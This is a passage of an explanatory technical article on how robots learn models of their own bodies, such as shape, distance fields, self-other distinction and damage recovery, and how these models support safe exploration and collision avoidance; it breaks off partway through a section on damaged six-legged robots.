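# Self-models in robots: how machines that model their own bodies explore safely and avoid damage

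## What is a robot's self-model, and what harm could it prevent?

A self-model is a robot's internal description of its own body. The robot uses it to predict the results of its actions, such as where its hand will be after its elbow turns or whether its next step will end in a fall. This lets the robot simulate a movement before making it and reject the movement if the predicted result looks harmful.

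Many robots have a self-model that an engineer wrote. A factory arm comes with a fixed one inside its controller, as *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) notes, and the customer may have no access to it. Research mostly concerns robots that learn their self-model by moving and observing the result, so that they can correct it when their body changes. In 2006, a four-legged robot corrected its self-model after losing part of a leg. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm that learned which points in space its body fills.

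The idea comes from cognitive neuroscience, where "body schema" means a person's understanding of their own body. Using a tool can change this schema. In one study that *Multi-Modal Learning of Keypoint Predictive Models for Visual Object Manipulation* (2020) cites, people who used a 40 cm tool moved as though their arm were longer.

### The body's share of the prediction

Let $s_t$ be the state at time $t$ (the robot's joint angles and speeds, and the positions of things around it) and $a_t$ the action, usually a set of motor commands. The next state is then

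$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t;\ b, e) + \omega_t$$

where $b$ stands for the body's parameters, such as link lengths, masses and gear ratios. The environment's parameters, $e$, include the friction of the floor and the weight of a box, and $\omega_t$ is random disturbance. Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto (2022), in *Context is Everything*, use nearly this form, but they put robot and surroundings into a single set of hidden factors. Splitting the set in two gives the definition: a self-model is the part of the prediction that rests on $b$.

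A world model is a learned model that predicts how the robot and its surroundings together will change after an action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model of "agent-environment dynamics".

The equation does not include the task, so a new goal alone leaves all of $f$ unchanged. Reuse across goals is therefore a strength of world models too, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes. Distinguishing the self-model from the world model matters when a new task brings new surroundings, because $e$ changes while $b$ stays the same. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) give the example of a tennis player who takes up badminton and must learn new rules but already knows how to run across a court and grip a racquet. Most learned world models cannot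 reuse knowledge of the body in this way. According to *BRICKS-WM* (2026), they typically mix the robot's dynamics with the environment's, so changing the robot means retraining the whole model.

Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, tested how much a separate self-model helps. They let six kinds of simulated robot move at random, trained a self-model on the recordings, and then trained a walking policy (the rule that chooses a robot's next action from what it senses) entirely inside that self-model. To make the robots jump, they rewarded upward speed instead of forward speed and collected no new data. The self-model's advantage over learning directly from the same amount of data grew with the robot's degrees of freedom, the independent ways its body can move, usually one per joint axis. The correlation was strong (R² = 0.90) but rests on only six robots.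 The jumping result shows that a self-model can be reused for a new goal in the same simulator, which is a weaker result than reuse in new surroundings.

$b$ and $e$ are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. The self-model that Hu and colleagues trained captured friction along with the robot's geometry and mass distribution, but friction depends on both the foot and the floor.

Self-models can be explicit or implicit. An explicit one is a description that a planner or an engineer can query, for example to check whether the forearm fills a particular point when the joints are at given angles. An implicit one is knowledge of the body inside a control network, where nobody can read it directly. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, wiggle and bob in rotation, and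 found a group of neurons that changed much less than the rest from one behaviour to the next. Damaging that group hurt performance more than damaging the task-specific neurons did. Controllers that practised only walking showed a much weaker split between stable and changing neurons. The researchers call the stable group a "self", and it fits the definition above in that it persists while tasks change. However, stability alone does not establish that those neurons encode link lengths or masses, and a safety check that requires the robot's reach cannot get it from them.

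### Layers of self-knowledge

The most basic layer of a self-model is shape, meaning the points in space that the body occupies in a given pose. Kinematics adds the relationship between joint angles and positions, so the robot can work out where its hand goes when its elbow turns by ten degrees. Dynamics adds mass, force and time, so the robot can predict how far its arm will travel after the command to stop and whether leaning will make it fall.

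The next layer is limits, meaning the load, heat and force that the parts can bear. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) lists maximum payload, joint torque and the opening width of the gripper among the constraints on a robot's work. The last layer is competence, meaning which tasks the robot can complete and how often it succeeds. Competence depends on all the other layers and on the surroundings, so it is the hardest to treat as a property of the body.

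A robot can have one layer of a self-model without the next. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) learned to tell its own body from others by matching what its camera saw with its proprioception, the sensing of its own joints. The resulting self-model, in the paper's words, "maps joint configurations to body occupancy but does not model physics". It can show that the robot's hand would hit a shelf, but not whether the robot would topple while reaching for it.

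### An arm with a tool it does not know about

Even the shape layer is enough to hurt someone. Suppose a robot arm's self-model gives its reach, fully stretched, as 0.70 m, and a person stands 0.80 m from its base. The predicted clearance is

0.80 m − 0.70 m = 0.10 m,

so the planner approves the movement. But the gripper holds a tool that sticks out by 0.15 m, and the self-model leaves it out. The true reach is 0.85 m and the true clearance is −0.05 m. The tool hits the person 5 cm before the arm has finished stretching.

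Nothing malfunctioned: the camera located the person correctly, the motors followed the controller's commands, and the subtraction was right. A wider safety margin would help only if it were at least as large as the error. A 5 cm margin would still allow the movement. A 15 cm margin would stop it, but would also prevent the arm from doing a good deal of harmless work when it is empty-handed.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* that controllers typically assume fixed tools, which can lead to collisions or overly cautious movement. Their arm takes the tool's geometry as an input. In its protective mode, it treats the region around the tool as part of its own body and makes longer detours around obstacles. The user still has to supply that geometry, so after a wrong entry the arm would again move as if it held a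 different tool. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026) extends the principle to humanoids by checking held objects, as well as the hands and the rest of the body, for collisions with the scene.

### The harms in question

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) follows machinery-safety terminology, in which "harm" means only injury or damage to health, and "risk" combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. Work on self-models needs a broader definition of harm that includes damage to objects and to the robot itself. *ANNIE* (2025) covers both kinds of harm by grading violations. It ranks unexpected contact between a person and a hazardous tool as critical, and equipment damage and task failure lowest.

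| Harm | How it happens | What the self-model must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a person | An arm, leg or held tool strikes someone | Shape, kinematics, stopping distance |
| Damage to objects | An elbow sweeps a shelf, or a grip crushes a cup | Shape, grip force |
| Fall | The robot loses its balance | Dynamics |
| Overload | A weight exceeds what a joint or gear can bear | Limits, and the weight of the load |
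| Overheating | A motor works too hard for too long | Limits over time |
| Failing midway | Strength, battery or skill runs out with the task half done | Competence |

Two of these are easy to overlook. A motor holding a heavy object draws current and heats up even when nothing moves, so a robot that monitors only its joint angles can't detect the heating. Stopping a task halfway can also be worse than never starting it, for instance when a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil or one end of a stretcher.

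The safe response depends on whether a robot can fall. An arm bolted to the floor can usually brake and stay where it is, but a robot that balances actively may collapse when its motors lose power, possibly onto somebody. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has drafted separate safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that balance actively. One harm can also lead to another. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes how a robot in training for a competition slammed into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks.

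*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types, which help estimate how much harm better self-models could prevent. The most common type is the robot falling onto a person (18 events), followed by a strike from an arm or the torso (15). Together with swinging legs (10) and instability while jointly carrying something (8), these account for 51 events, or about 40%, in which the robot's own balance or limbs caused the harm. Better self-models probably couldn't prevent all 51, since an arm can also strike someone the robot failed to see. They would help less with another 30 events involving perception errors, navigation conflicts and startled people.

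A robot can also hurt someone when nothing is wrong with its body. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". An accurate model of the leg protects a child only if the robot can also detect where the child is and is designed to avoid kicking them.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost limit

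Many robots now learn skills by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The robot acts, receives a numerical reward (for distance walked, say), and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. After many rounds it may walk well, but the procedure doesn't discourage harm unless the reward includes a penalty for it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), unconstrained learners in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, earned high rewards while breaking the safety limits.

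The usual remedy is to count harm separately, as a cost. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the standard constrained form, which for a single cost is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $d$ is the limit on harm. The factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later events count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many runs. Lee and colleagues, for example, add a cost of 1 whenever their arm's body collides with something, and another 1 whenever its hand moves faster than 0.5 m/s. Because cost and reward are summed separately, the robot cannot offset the cost of a collision by finishing the job faster.

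One weakness of the limit is that it applies to an average. Suppose a collision counts as 1 toward the limit, a run contains at most one collision, and $d$ is 0.01 (ignoring $\gamma$). A robot that makes 1,000 runs a day could hit someone ten times a day and still satisfy the constraint. Kushwaha and Biron distinguish two stricter requirements: that the limit hold at every step, or that the robot stay within the safe states for a whole run with at least some stated probability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticizes the use of averages, because a single violation can be catastrophic in collision avoidance.

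The formula has a second gap, which matters more for a robot that learns in a real room. It constrains only the final policy, not the ones the robot tries during training. A walking robot that falls 2,000 times before it finds a gait that keeps it upright has still met a budget of zero. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, say that researchers often conflate "safe convergence", where only the final policy must respect the limit, with "safe exploration", where every policy must respect it throughout training. Safe convergence is enough in a simulator, where a fall wastes only computing time.

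When a robot learns on hardware, the requirement has to hold in every round of learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for every episode $n$ from 1 to $N$, where $J_c(\pi_n)$ is the expected cost of the policy used in episode $n$. This is far harder to satisfy, because a learner with no prior knowledge finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Prior knowledge can avoid this problem, and a self-model is one form of it, since a robot can use the model to predict that a step will end in a fall without taking the step.

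### What more data can settle

Predictions go wrong for two reasons. Some error is irreducible, or "aleatoric". For example, a wheel slips a little differently each time, and further trials only give a more exact measure of the scatter. The $\omega_t$ in the first equation represents this kind of error. The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data, and more of the right data would reduce it. A robot that has never measured how heavy its own forearm is has this kind of uncertainty.

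The boundary between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, depends on what the model includes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that a change of context can turn one kind into the other. For example, variation in a robot's steps may look random until someone adds a temperature sensor and finds that warm joints move more freely.

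Collecting more of the same data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, even though textbooks often define it as the uncertainty that more data will remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example in which a hidden coin decides the outcome in situation B but has no influence in situation A. A learner that sees only A can collect a million observations without learning anything about B, while a single observation from B would remove the uncertainty.

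The arm with the tool is in much the same position. Ten thousand reaches with an empty gripper would measure the arm's 0.70 m reach to the millimetre but give no information about what the gripper might hold later. Touching the tool's tip once to a wall at a known distance would supply the missing 0.15 m, provided that the self-model treats reach as a variable. If it stores reach as a constant, it can't use the measurement, and its predicted clearance of 0.10 m doesn't account for uncertainty about the tool.

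## How does a robot learn the shape of its own body?

A self-model of shape is a function with two inputs: a point in space $x$ and a set of joint angles $q$. Its output is the point's occupancy, meaning whether the robot's body fills that point in that pose:

$$F(x,q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the body fills } x \text{ at joint angles } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An engineer can compute $F$ from the robot's drawings. A robot can also learn it by moving at random in front of a camera:

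1. The controller picks random joint angles and the motors move the arm there. Roboticists call this motor babbling.
2. Once the arm has settled, the controller stores the joint readings together with a camera image.
3. Software separates the robot from the background. A depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows, yields points on the robot's surface. An ordinary camera yields only a flat silhouette.
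4. A neural network takes the stored joint angles and predicts what the camera recorded. Training adjusts the network to shrink the difference between the prediction and the recording.
5. After training, the robot can enter joint angles it has never tried and get back the points its body would fill, without moving and without the camera.

If the arm from the earlier example had held the tool in its gripper while babbling, and the software had counted the tool as part of the robot, the arm's self-model would have included the tool.

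### Learning the distance to the body

Later work builds on the arm that Chen and colleagues described in 2021. Their network returns a signed distance $\varphi(x,q)$ instead of a yes or no. The value is positive outside the body, zero on its surface and negative inside. A point 3 cm outside the forearm gets +0.03 m, and a point 1 cm inside it gets −0.01 m.

A signed distance is more useful to a planner than plain occupancy because it shows how close a near miss was. It also has a slope. Moving a point one centimetre straight away from the body raises $\varphi$ by one centimetre, and the planner can calculate how much a slight turn of the elbow changes $\varphi$. It can therefore work out which joint to turn, and in which direction, to gain clearance.

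The network processes the point's coordinates and the joint angles in separate branches, then combines the results. This lets the robot process a pose once and then test thousands of points against it.

Five depth cameras around the physical arm recorded 7,888 samples. Each sample took about 8 seconds, for a total of about 17.5 hours of babbling, and training took roughly a day. The resulting self-model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or about a centimetre for a workspace one metre across.

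To touch a target, the robot uses gradient descent. It starts from a set of joint angles, calculates how each joint affects the distance between hand and target, changes the angles a little to reduce that distance, and repeats. This can drive the arm into an obstacle, so when one is in the way, the robot searches for a path instead. The search method, RRT*, grows a tree of poses from the current one. It adds only poses that pass a collision test, and it reconnects branches whenever it finds a shorter route.

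The collision test takes points on the obstacle's surface, adds up the self-model's values there and compares the total with a threshold. If the values are plain distances, the test can miss a small contact. If 99 of 100 surface points are 5 cm clear of the arm and one is 1 cm inside it, the total is 99 × 0.05 − 0.01 = 4.94 m, compared with 5.00 m if all 100 points were 5 cm clear. The smallest value, −0.01 m, would reveal the contact.

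### Three bad plans out of 95

Chen and colleagues gave a simulated arm 100 tasks with an obstacle in the way. In 95 of them, the planner found a path that the self-model predicted would be free of collisions. Of those paths, 92 were collision-free and the other three would have hit the obstacle.

The five tasks without a plan were merely left unfinished. The three wrong approvals are more serious, because the collision test was the last check before the robot moved. Three in 95 is 3.2%, about three times the limit of 0.01 per run in the earlier example, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The robot could not have told the three bad plans from the 92 good ones, since all 95 had passed the same test.

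The failure rate also depends on how the planner chooses paths. RRT* favours short paths, and the shortest path around an obstacle passes close to it, where a one-centimetre error in the predicted shape can cause a collision. A self-model that is accurate on average can therefore do worse on the paths the planner selects. A stricter threshold would probably reject some plans that lead to collisions, but the planner would also fail to find a path for more tasks.

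### A stuck motor and an added stick

The same researchers then disabled a motor in the physical arm and, separately, attached a stick to its body. A mismatch between the predicted and observed shapes showed that something was wrong, and a single 3D observation was enough to diagnose the kind of change.

To diagnose the problem, the robot uses its self-model to search for the joint angles whose predicted shape best fits the observed one. If a motor is stuck, some set of angles fits well but differs from the commanded angles at the stuck joint. With the stick attached, no angles fit, because the original body never takes that shape in any pose. Updating the self-model took about 8 minutes and 50 new examples, under 1% of the original data, since most of the body had not changed.

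The stick poses the same problem as the tool in the earlier example. The robot was able to solve it here because five cameras were filming the arm. Legged robots in the field don't have cameras around them, so they need other ways to recover.

Boyuan Chen, one of the researchers, said on Columbia Engineering's website that they did this work because "robots need to take care of themselves". According to the same account, an explicit self-model also helps bystanders, who can look at it, see when it shows the robot's arm as too short, and prepare for what the robot might do.

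### One ordinary camera

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) replaced the five calibrated depth cameras with a single fixed colour camera, using a robot arm with four joints. Their paper, *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

A single silhouette is ambiguous, because a long forearm that points towards the camera looks like a short one. The network must therefore learn a solid body from flat pictures. For each pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene and tests 64 points along it. For each point the network returns a density $\sigma_k$, which is above zero where the body is, and a visibility $\alpha_k$, which is zero where the camera cannot see the point. The predicted brightness of the pixel is

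$$\text{pixel} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,\alpha_k$$

Rays that hit the arm produce bright pixels, and the rest produce dark ones. Training compares the predicted picture with the real silhouette, pixel by pixel. The visibility term matters because the far side of the arm is solid but adds nothing to the picture. When the researchers tried the standard rendering formulas from neural radiance fields, a method that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, they got only black images.

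Their own method could also produce black images, because most of each picture is background and a network can achieve a low error by predicting no robot at all. The researchers restarted training whenever this happened, and for the first 200 training steps they used only the central part of the image, where the arm fills more of the frame.

Depth information comes from the arm's movement. The first two joints turn and tilt everything above them, so moving them changes the camera's view as if the camera had moved around a stationary arm. The software adjusts each point's coordinates for this movement before passing them to the network. The paper presents the method as needing no prior kinematic knowledge, but this step uses hand-specified axes for two of the four joints.

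Each of the arm's four joints moved in steps of 9° between −90° and +90°, which gives 21 positions per joint and 21⁴ = 194,481 possible poses. The researchers used 10,000 images for training and validation, about 5% of that number, so the network had to infer the arm's shape in the other poses. The trained self-model is 333 KB. Using it, the physical arm traced a spiral in the air and moved around an obstacle whose position the researchers had entered in advance. Testing a full grid of 640,000 points took 0.3 seconds on a desktop graphics card. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers 15 cm in that time, so a check of that size should be finished before the arm moves. A planner that tests only the points on nearby obstacles needs far fewer queries.

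Hu and colleagues also simulated damage from an overload by fitting the arm with a bent second link. The predicted silhouette no longer matched the camera image, which revealed the damage. They then retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images, and the gap between prediction and image shrank.

A robot that is still babbling has no self-model to protect it, so Hu and colleagues used a simple substitute. If a joint failed to reach its target within one second, the controller treated this as a collision and stopped moving the arm in that direction. This limits how hard the arm pushes but detects a collision only after contact, which is acceptable for a small arm alone on a bench but much less so for a large arm near people.

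### A good picture can hide a wrong body

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy only on 2D images because they had no instrument for measuring the real arm's 3D shape, a limitation they acknowledge. The images were also easy ones, showing painted arms against a plain background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tests the method on noisy, cluttered images.

Even with perfect images, a close visual match is weak evidence that a model has the body's geometry right. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) built two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that were identical except for the position and direction of the joint axes. One model got its axes from fitting images, and the other from measurements of how the end of the arm moved. The two differed by 0.55 decibels on a standard score of image quality, but the image-fitted model misplaced the end of the arm by 34.19 mm on average,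 compared with 2.49 mm for the other. When they changed the background from white to black, the less accurate model got the better image score.

Precise planning inside a self-model shows only that the solver works correctly, so it isn't good evidence that the model is accurate. For both models, a solver found joint angles that put the predicted hand within about 0.03 mm of the target. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, the average errors were 2.28 mm and 7.64 mm.

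Hu and colleagues' bent-link result therefore shows that the model recovered the arm's silhouette, but it doesn't show how accurately the model recovered the arm's position in space. A robot that relies on a learned shape near people needs at least some checks against a measured position, such as touching a known point or tracking a marker on its hand.

### Which of these bodies is mine?

In the experiments so far, the robot was the only body in view. A humanoid in a room with people has to pick out its own body first, or it will learn the wrong shape.

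*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* describes how a Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid, does this without labels or any description of its body. A fixed camera watches the robot from about two metres away. A ready-made segmentation program extracts two silhouettes from each image, either of the robot and a person or, in simulation, of two identical robots.

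The method relies on timing. The posture that the robot's joint sensors measure now should match one of the silhouettes in the current image, but it probably matches none in an image from another moment. One network turns the joint angles and the robot's heading into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. The similarity $s_k$ measures how well silhouette $k$ agrees with the posture. The software turns the similarities into weights:

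$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+e^{s_2/\tau}}$$

It then blends the two silhouettes' numbers by these weights. Training rewards the networks when the blend matches the robot's posture at that moment better than blends from other moments do. Because the person moves independently of the robot's joints, only giving weight to the robot's silhouette improves the match, and over many images the weight shifts there.

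The constant $\tau$ controls how much the weighting favors the better match. Suppose the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79. With the value the researchers used, $\tau$ = 0.003, the better match gets 97% of the weight. With $\tau$ = 0.3 it gets 51%, so nearly half of the blend comes from the person. In their tests, raising $\tau$ from 0.003 to 0.3 was enough on its own to reduce accuracy from 99.69% to 68.84%.

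*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* reports that a network identified the robot's own body with 99.69% accuracy beside a person and 99.50% beside an identical robot. The network could not have achieved the second result just by learning what robots look like, because the two robots look the same. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since replaced, received the scene and the joint angles. It chose correctly 43% of the time beside a person and 62% beside a robot, where guessing would give 50%.

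The chosen silhouettes then train an occupancy model in much the same way as for the four-joint arm, using density and visibility along camera rays. The input is larger, with 29 joint angles plus seven numbers for the position and orientation of the whole body. The network processes the torso and each limb separately before combining them.

To find out how much the first stage matters, the researchers deliberately swapped some of the robot's silhouettes for those of the other body. They measured the overlap between the predicted and the true silhouette, where 1 is a perfect match:

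| Training silhouettes that show the robot | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

With the robot's own choices the overlap was also 0.902, so an error rate below 0.5% did no measurable harm. At 90%, the model kept the main shape but began to include "ghost occupancy" around the other body. This could be dangerous because robots commonly delete their own body from their map of obstacles, so that they do not try to avoid their own arms. If the self-model includes space where a person is standing, the robot could delete the person from the map as well.

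The researchers then used the self-model to control the physical robot. In 50 attempts to touch a small lamp on a table, the robot succeeded 44 times, bringing the centre of its hand within 100 mm of the lamp. The average distance was 51.3 mm. In a harder test, the arm had to reach the lamp through a round hole, 200 mm across, in a board. The robot reached the lamp in 10 of 14 settings, but this figure doesn't measure how often it collided with something.

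A threshold of 100 mm is suitable when the hand is 140 mm long and the lamp lights up at a touch. It is coarse for avoiding people, because even the average reaching error is as large as the overlap in the earlier tool example.

The robot also imitated whole-body human postures, with an average error of 36.1 mm over 50 poses. It needed external support while doing so because its self-model leaves out physics.

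### Soft bodies without joint angles

All of these self-models take joint angles as input, but a soft rubber hand may have no joints to measure. It bends along its whole length, and a full description of its shape would need infinitely many numbers. Its material also weakens with use, so equations that fit a new hand may not fit an old one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, replace joint angles with a camera image. Their method, which they earlier called Neural Jacobian Fields, learns how each motor command moves each point of the body:

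$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u$$

Here $I$ is the current image, $\delta u$ is a small change in the commands and $\delta x$ is the resulting movement of the point $x$. The matrix $J$, called a Jacobian, contains one sensitivity for each combination of command and direction. Suppose raising the air pressure in a soft finger by one unit moves the fingertip 3 mm and the knuckle 0.5 mm. Raising it by two units should then move them 6 mm and 1 mm, without moving the neighbouring finger. The network learns which motor drives which part from such differences.

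Twelve depth cameras filmed each robot for two to three hours to collect training data. The robot received a random command, settled, and then received a slightly different one. Tracking software measured how far every pixel moved between the two. From one camera's image, the network predicted the robot's 3D movement and converted it into the pixel movement that a second camera should have recorded. The difference between the predicted and recorded movement was the training error. After training, the system needs only one camera, and the controller calculates new commands about 12 times a second.

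Li and colleagues tested the method on four machines:

- A rigid robot hand with 16 degrees of freedom closed and opened with errors below 3° per joint and 4 mm per fingertip.
- A cheap 3D-printed arm with loose gears drew shapes in the air with an average error below 6 mm.
- A soft pneumatic hand that cost $300, mounted on a conventional arm, took a tool out of a glass and pushed an apple with it.
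- A soft wrist reached its target to within 7.3 mm after the researchers had glued on a rod with 350 g of weights, which made it tilt visibly. They did not retrain the model.

The weighted wrist succeeded because the controller uses camera images to correct the error after each small step, so the Jacobian only has to be roughly right. Preventing harm also requires checking movements in advance. An occupancy model can check a pose at the other end of the workspace before the robot moves. A Jacobian field describes the body as it looks now and the effect of small changes, so a planner would have to chain many small predictions to check a long movement, and their errors would add up.

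The method also assumes that the robot moves slowly and settles after each command, so it leaves out momentum. It can't use information the camera doesn't capture, such as whether a robot's foot is touching the ground or how firmly a finger is pressing. The random commands are risky too, so the researchers set a safe range for each motor by hand before training.

### When the design file is the better self-model

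Most robots come with a design file that lists their parts, joints and often masses. For a rigid, factory-made arm in good condition, this file is usually a better self-model of shape than a learned one. Li and colleagues explain that this is because manufacturers build such arms from stiff, precisely machined parts with an accurate sensor in every joint, so an expert can reliably predict how they will move.

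The file also covers surfaces that no camera has seen and joint angles that the robot has never tried, where learned models are weaker. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a self-model that reproduces the robot's shape more sharply than an earlier learned one, but gives worse results over a larger range of joint angles. When balance matters, a design file that includes masses supplies information that the humanoid's learned model lacked. Existing systems that let humanoids imitate people while standing freely depend on body models that engineers provide.

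A robot that gets its shape from a design file can still use signed distances. *Representing Robot Geometry as Distance Fields* (2023) converts a known body into a smooth distance function. In simulated tests, one arm had to reach a target without hitting another arm. It succeeded in 87% of cases with the distance function, 84% with a set of spheres approximating the body, and 63% with the detailed surface mesh.

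The file describes the robot that the engineers intended, and Chen and colleagues point out that the robot as built may differ. Chen and Tan measured the difference on a real six-joint arm. They attached a visual marker to its end and moved one joint at a time. If $T(q)$ is the marker's position and orientation when the joint is at angle $q$, the movement between two angles is

$$T(q_b)\,T(q_a)^{-1} = A\,e^{\hat{\eta}\,(q_b-q_a)}A^{-1}$$

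where $\hat{\eta}$ describes the joint's axis and $A$ describes everything between the base and that joint. Everything beyond the joint has cancelled out, including the way the marker is mounted. A swinging door works the same way: a sticker anywhere on it traces an arc around the hinge, so the arc reveals where the hinge is.

The measurement needed only 6 to 25 marker readings per joint. In a separate simulated test, the researchers solved for all seven axes of an arm together. This problem has 34 unknowns and each reading supplies at most six constraints, so solving it takes at least six readings. Results were unstable with four readings, but errors fell below a millimetre with eight.

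On the real, undamaged arm, the learned model predicted the marker's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for the manufacturer's model, which the researchers had also aligned to the marker readings. The learned model was more accurate in 13 of 15 poses. The manufacturer's model did better at reaching, with a median error of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm on the 12 targets that both models could solve. The two models used different solvers, and the joints stayed within 20° of zero, so these results don't show which model is better in general.

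The differences between the body and its file are much larger when a link is bent, a finger is soft, gears are loose, or a home-built arm never had an accurate file. In those cases the robot has to measure itself. If the rest of the arm still matches the file, the robot can keep the file and measure only the part that has changed, such as the 15 cm tool in its gripper.

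## How does a robot keep working after its body changes?

A robot with a broken leg can recover in three steps. It detects that its movements no longer match its predictions, identifies what has changed, and finds a new way to move. Several successful methods skip the second step, so the robot walks again but cannot report what broke.

Robots can usually detect damage easily. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, measured how far a six-legged robot walked in three seconds with a standard gait. It covered 0.78 m undamaged and at most 0.26 m with damaged legs, and it fell over without one hind leg. The robot's own camera gave similar distances, so it could detect the drop in performance without outside instruments. Finding the cause is harder. When a leg snaps below the last joint, for example, every motor and sensor may still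 work, so no component reports a fault.

### Fifteen guesses about one body

The four-legged robot of 2006, which a team at Cornell University built, went through all three steps. It had eight motorized joints, a sensor in each joint and two tilt sensors. At first it had no description of how its parts fitted together. Its software worked with 15 competing self-models, each a small physics simulation of a possible body:

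1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software adjusts the 15 candidates so that their simulated tilts come closer to the recorded ones.
3. It searches for the movement about which the candidates disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software returns to step 2 with the new measurement.
5. After 16 movements, the software takes the most accurate candidate and searches inside it for a way to walk.

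The third step made the method influential. Let $\hat y_i(a)$ be the tilt that candidate $i$ predicts for movement $a$, and $\bar y(a)$ the average of the 15 predictions. If variance measures the disagreement, the robot chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\big(\hat y_i(a)-\bar y(a)\big)^2$$

Suppose all 15 candidate models predict that lifting the front leg will tilt the body 5° to the left. The robot cannot learn which model is better by lifting that leg. If eight models predict that another movement will tilt the body 5° to the left and seven predict 5° to the right, the tilt that results will be evidence against about half of them.

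The team compared this method with two baselines that used random movements. One baseline made all 16 movements before building its models. The other alternated between moving and modelling, as the full method does. Each method ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after, with similar amounts of computing. The damage removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm.

| How the robot chose its movements | Runs with the correct body plan | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
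|---|---|---|
| At random, modelling afterwards | 7 of 30 | 5.60 cm |
| At random, modelling in between | 8 of 30 | 4.55 cm |
| By disagreement | 13 of 30 | 2.17 cm |

The difference between 13 and 8 correct runs could be chance. The leg-length result is much stronger, because the error was less than half as large and varied far less from run to run. Still, the best method got the body plan wrong in 17 of 30 runs.

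A robot in the field can't check its self-model against its true body, but it can measure how much its candidate self-models disagree. Across the 30 disagreement-driven runs before the damage, disagreement and true error had a rank correlation of 0.425. This correlation is useful but weak, accounting for only about 18% of the variation in the ranks, and the candidates can agree on a wrong body. The team used agreement to choose one of the 30 runs, then used that run's best self-model for everything that followed, including the tests after the damage.

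With that self-model, the software generated 30 gaits, and the physical robot tried each one. The gaits moved the robot forward, while 30 random behaviours showed no such trend. The distances it travelled did not match the predictions exactly, and the team suspected friction, which the simulation handled poorly. After the damage, the robot also found a gait that compensated for the shorter leg.

The robot could recover from only a narrow kind of damage. Before the damage, its software could consider any flat arrangement of eight limbs. Afterwards, the software kept the body plan fixed and could change only the sizes of the limbs. This was enough to handle a shortened leg, but would not have worked for a jammed joint or a part that had come loose and reattached somewhere else.

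### Finding the missing parts, or relearning the motion

*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) lets the body plan change. Its six-legged robot describes its body as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each leg segment that is present. A rule removes impossible bodies, such as one where a thigh is missing but a segment below it is present. Each leg has three segments and can be in four states, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible bodies instead of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 that the raw list allows.

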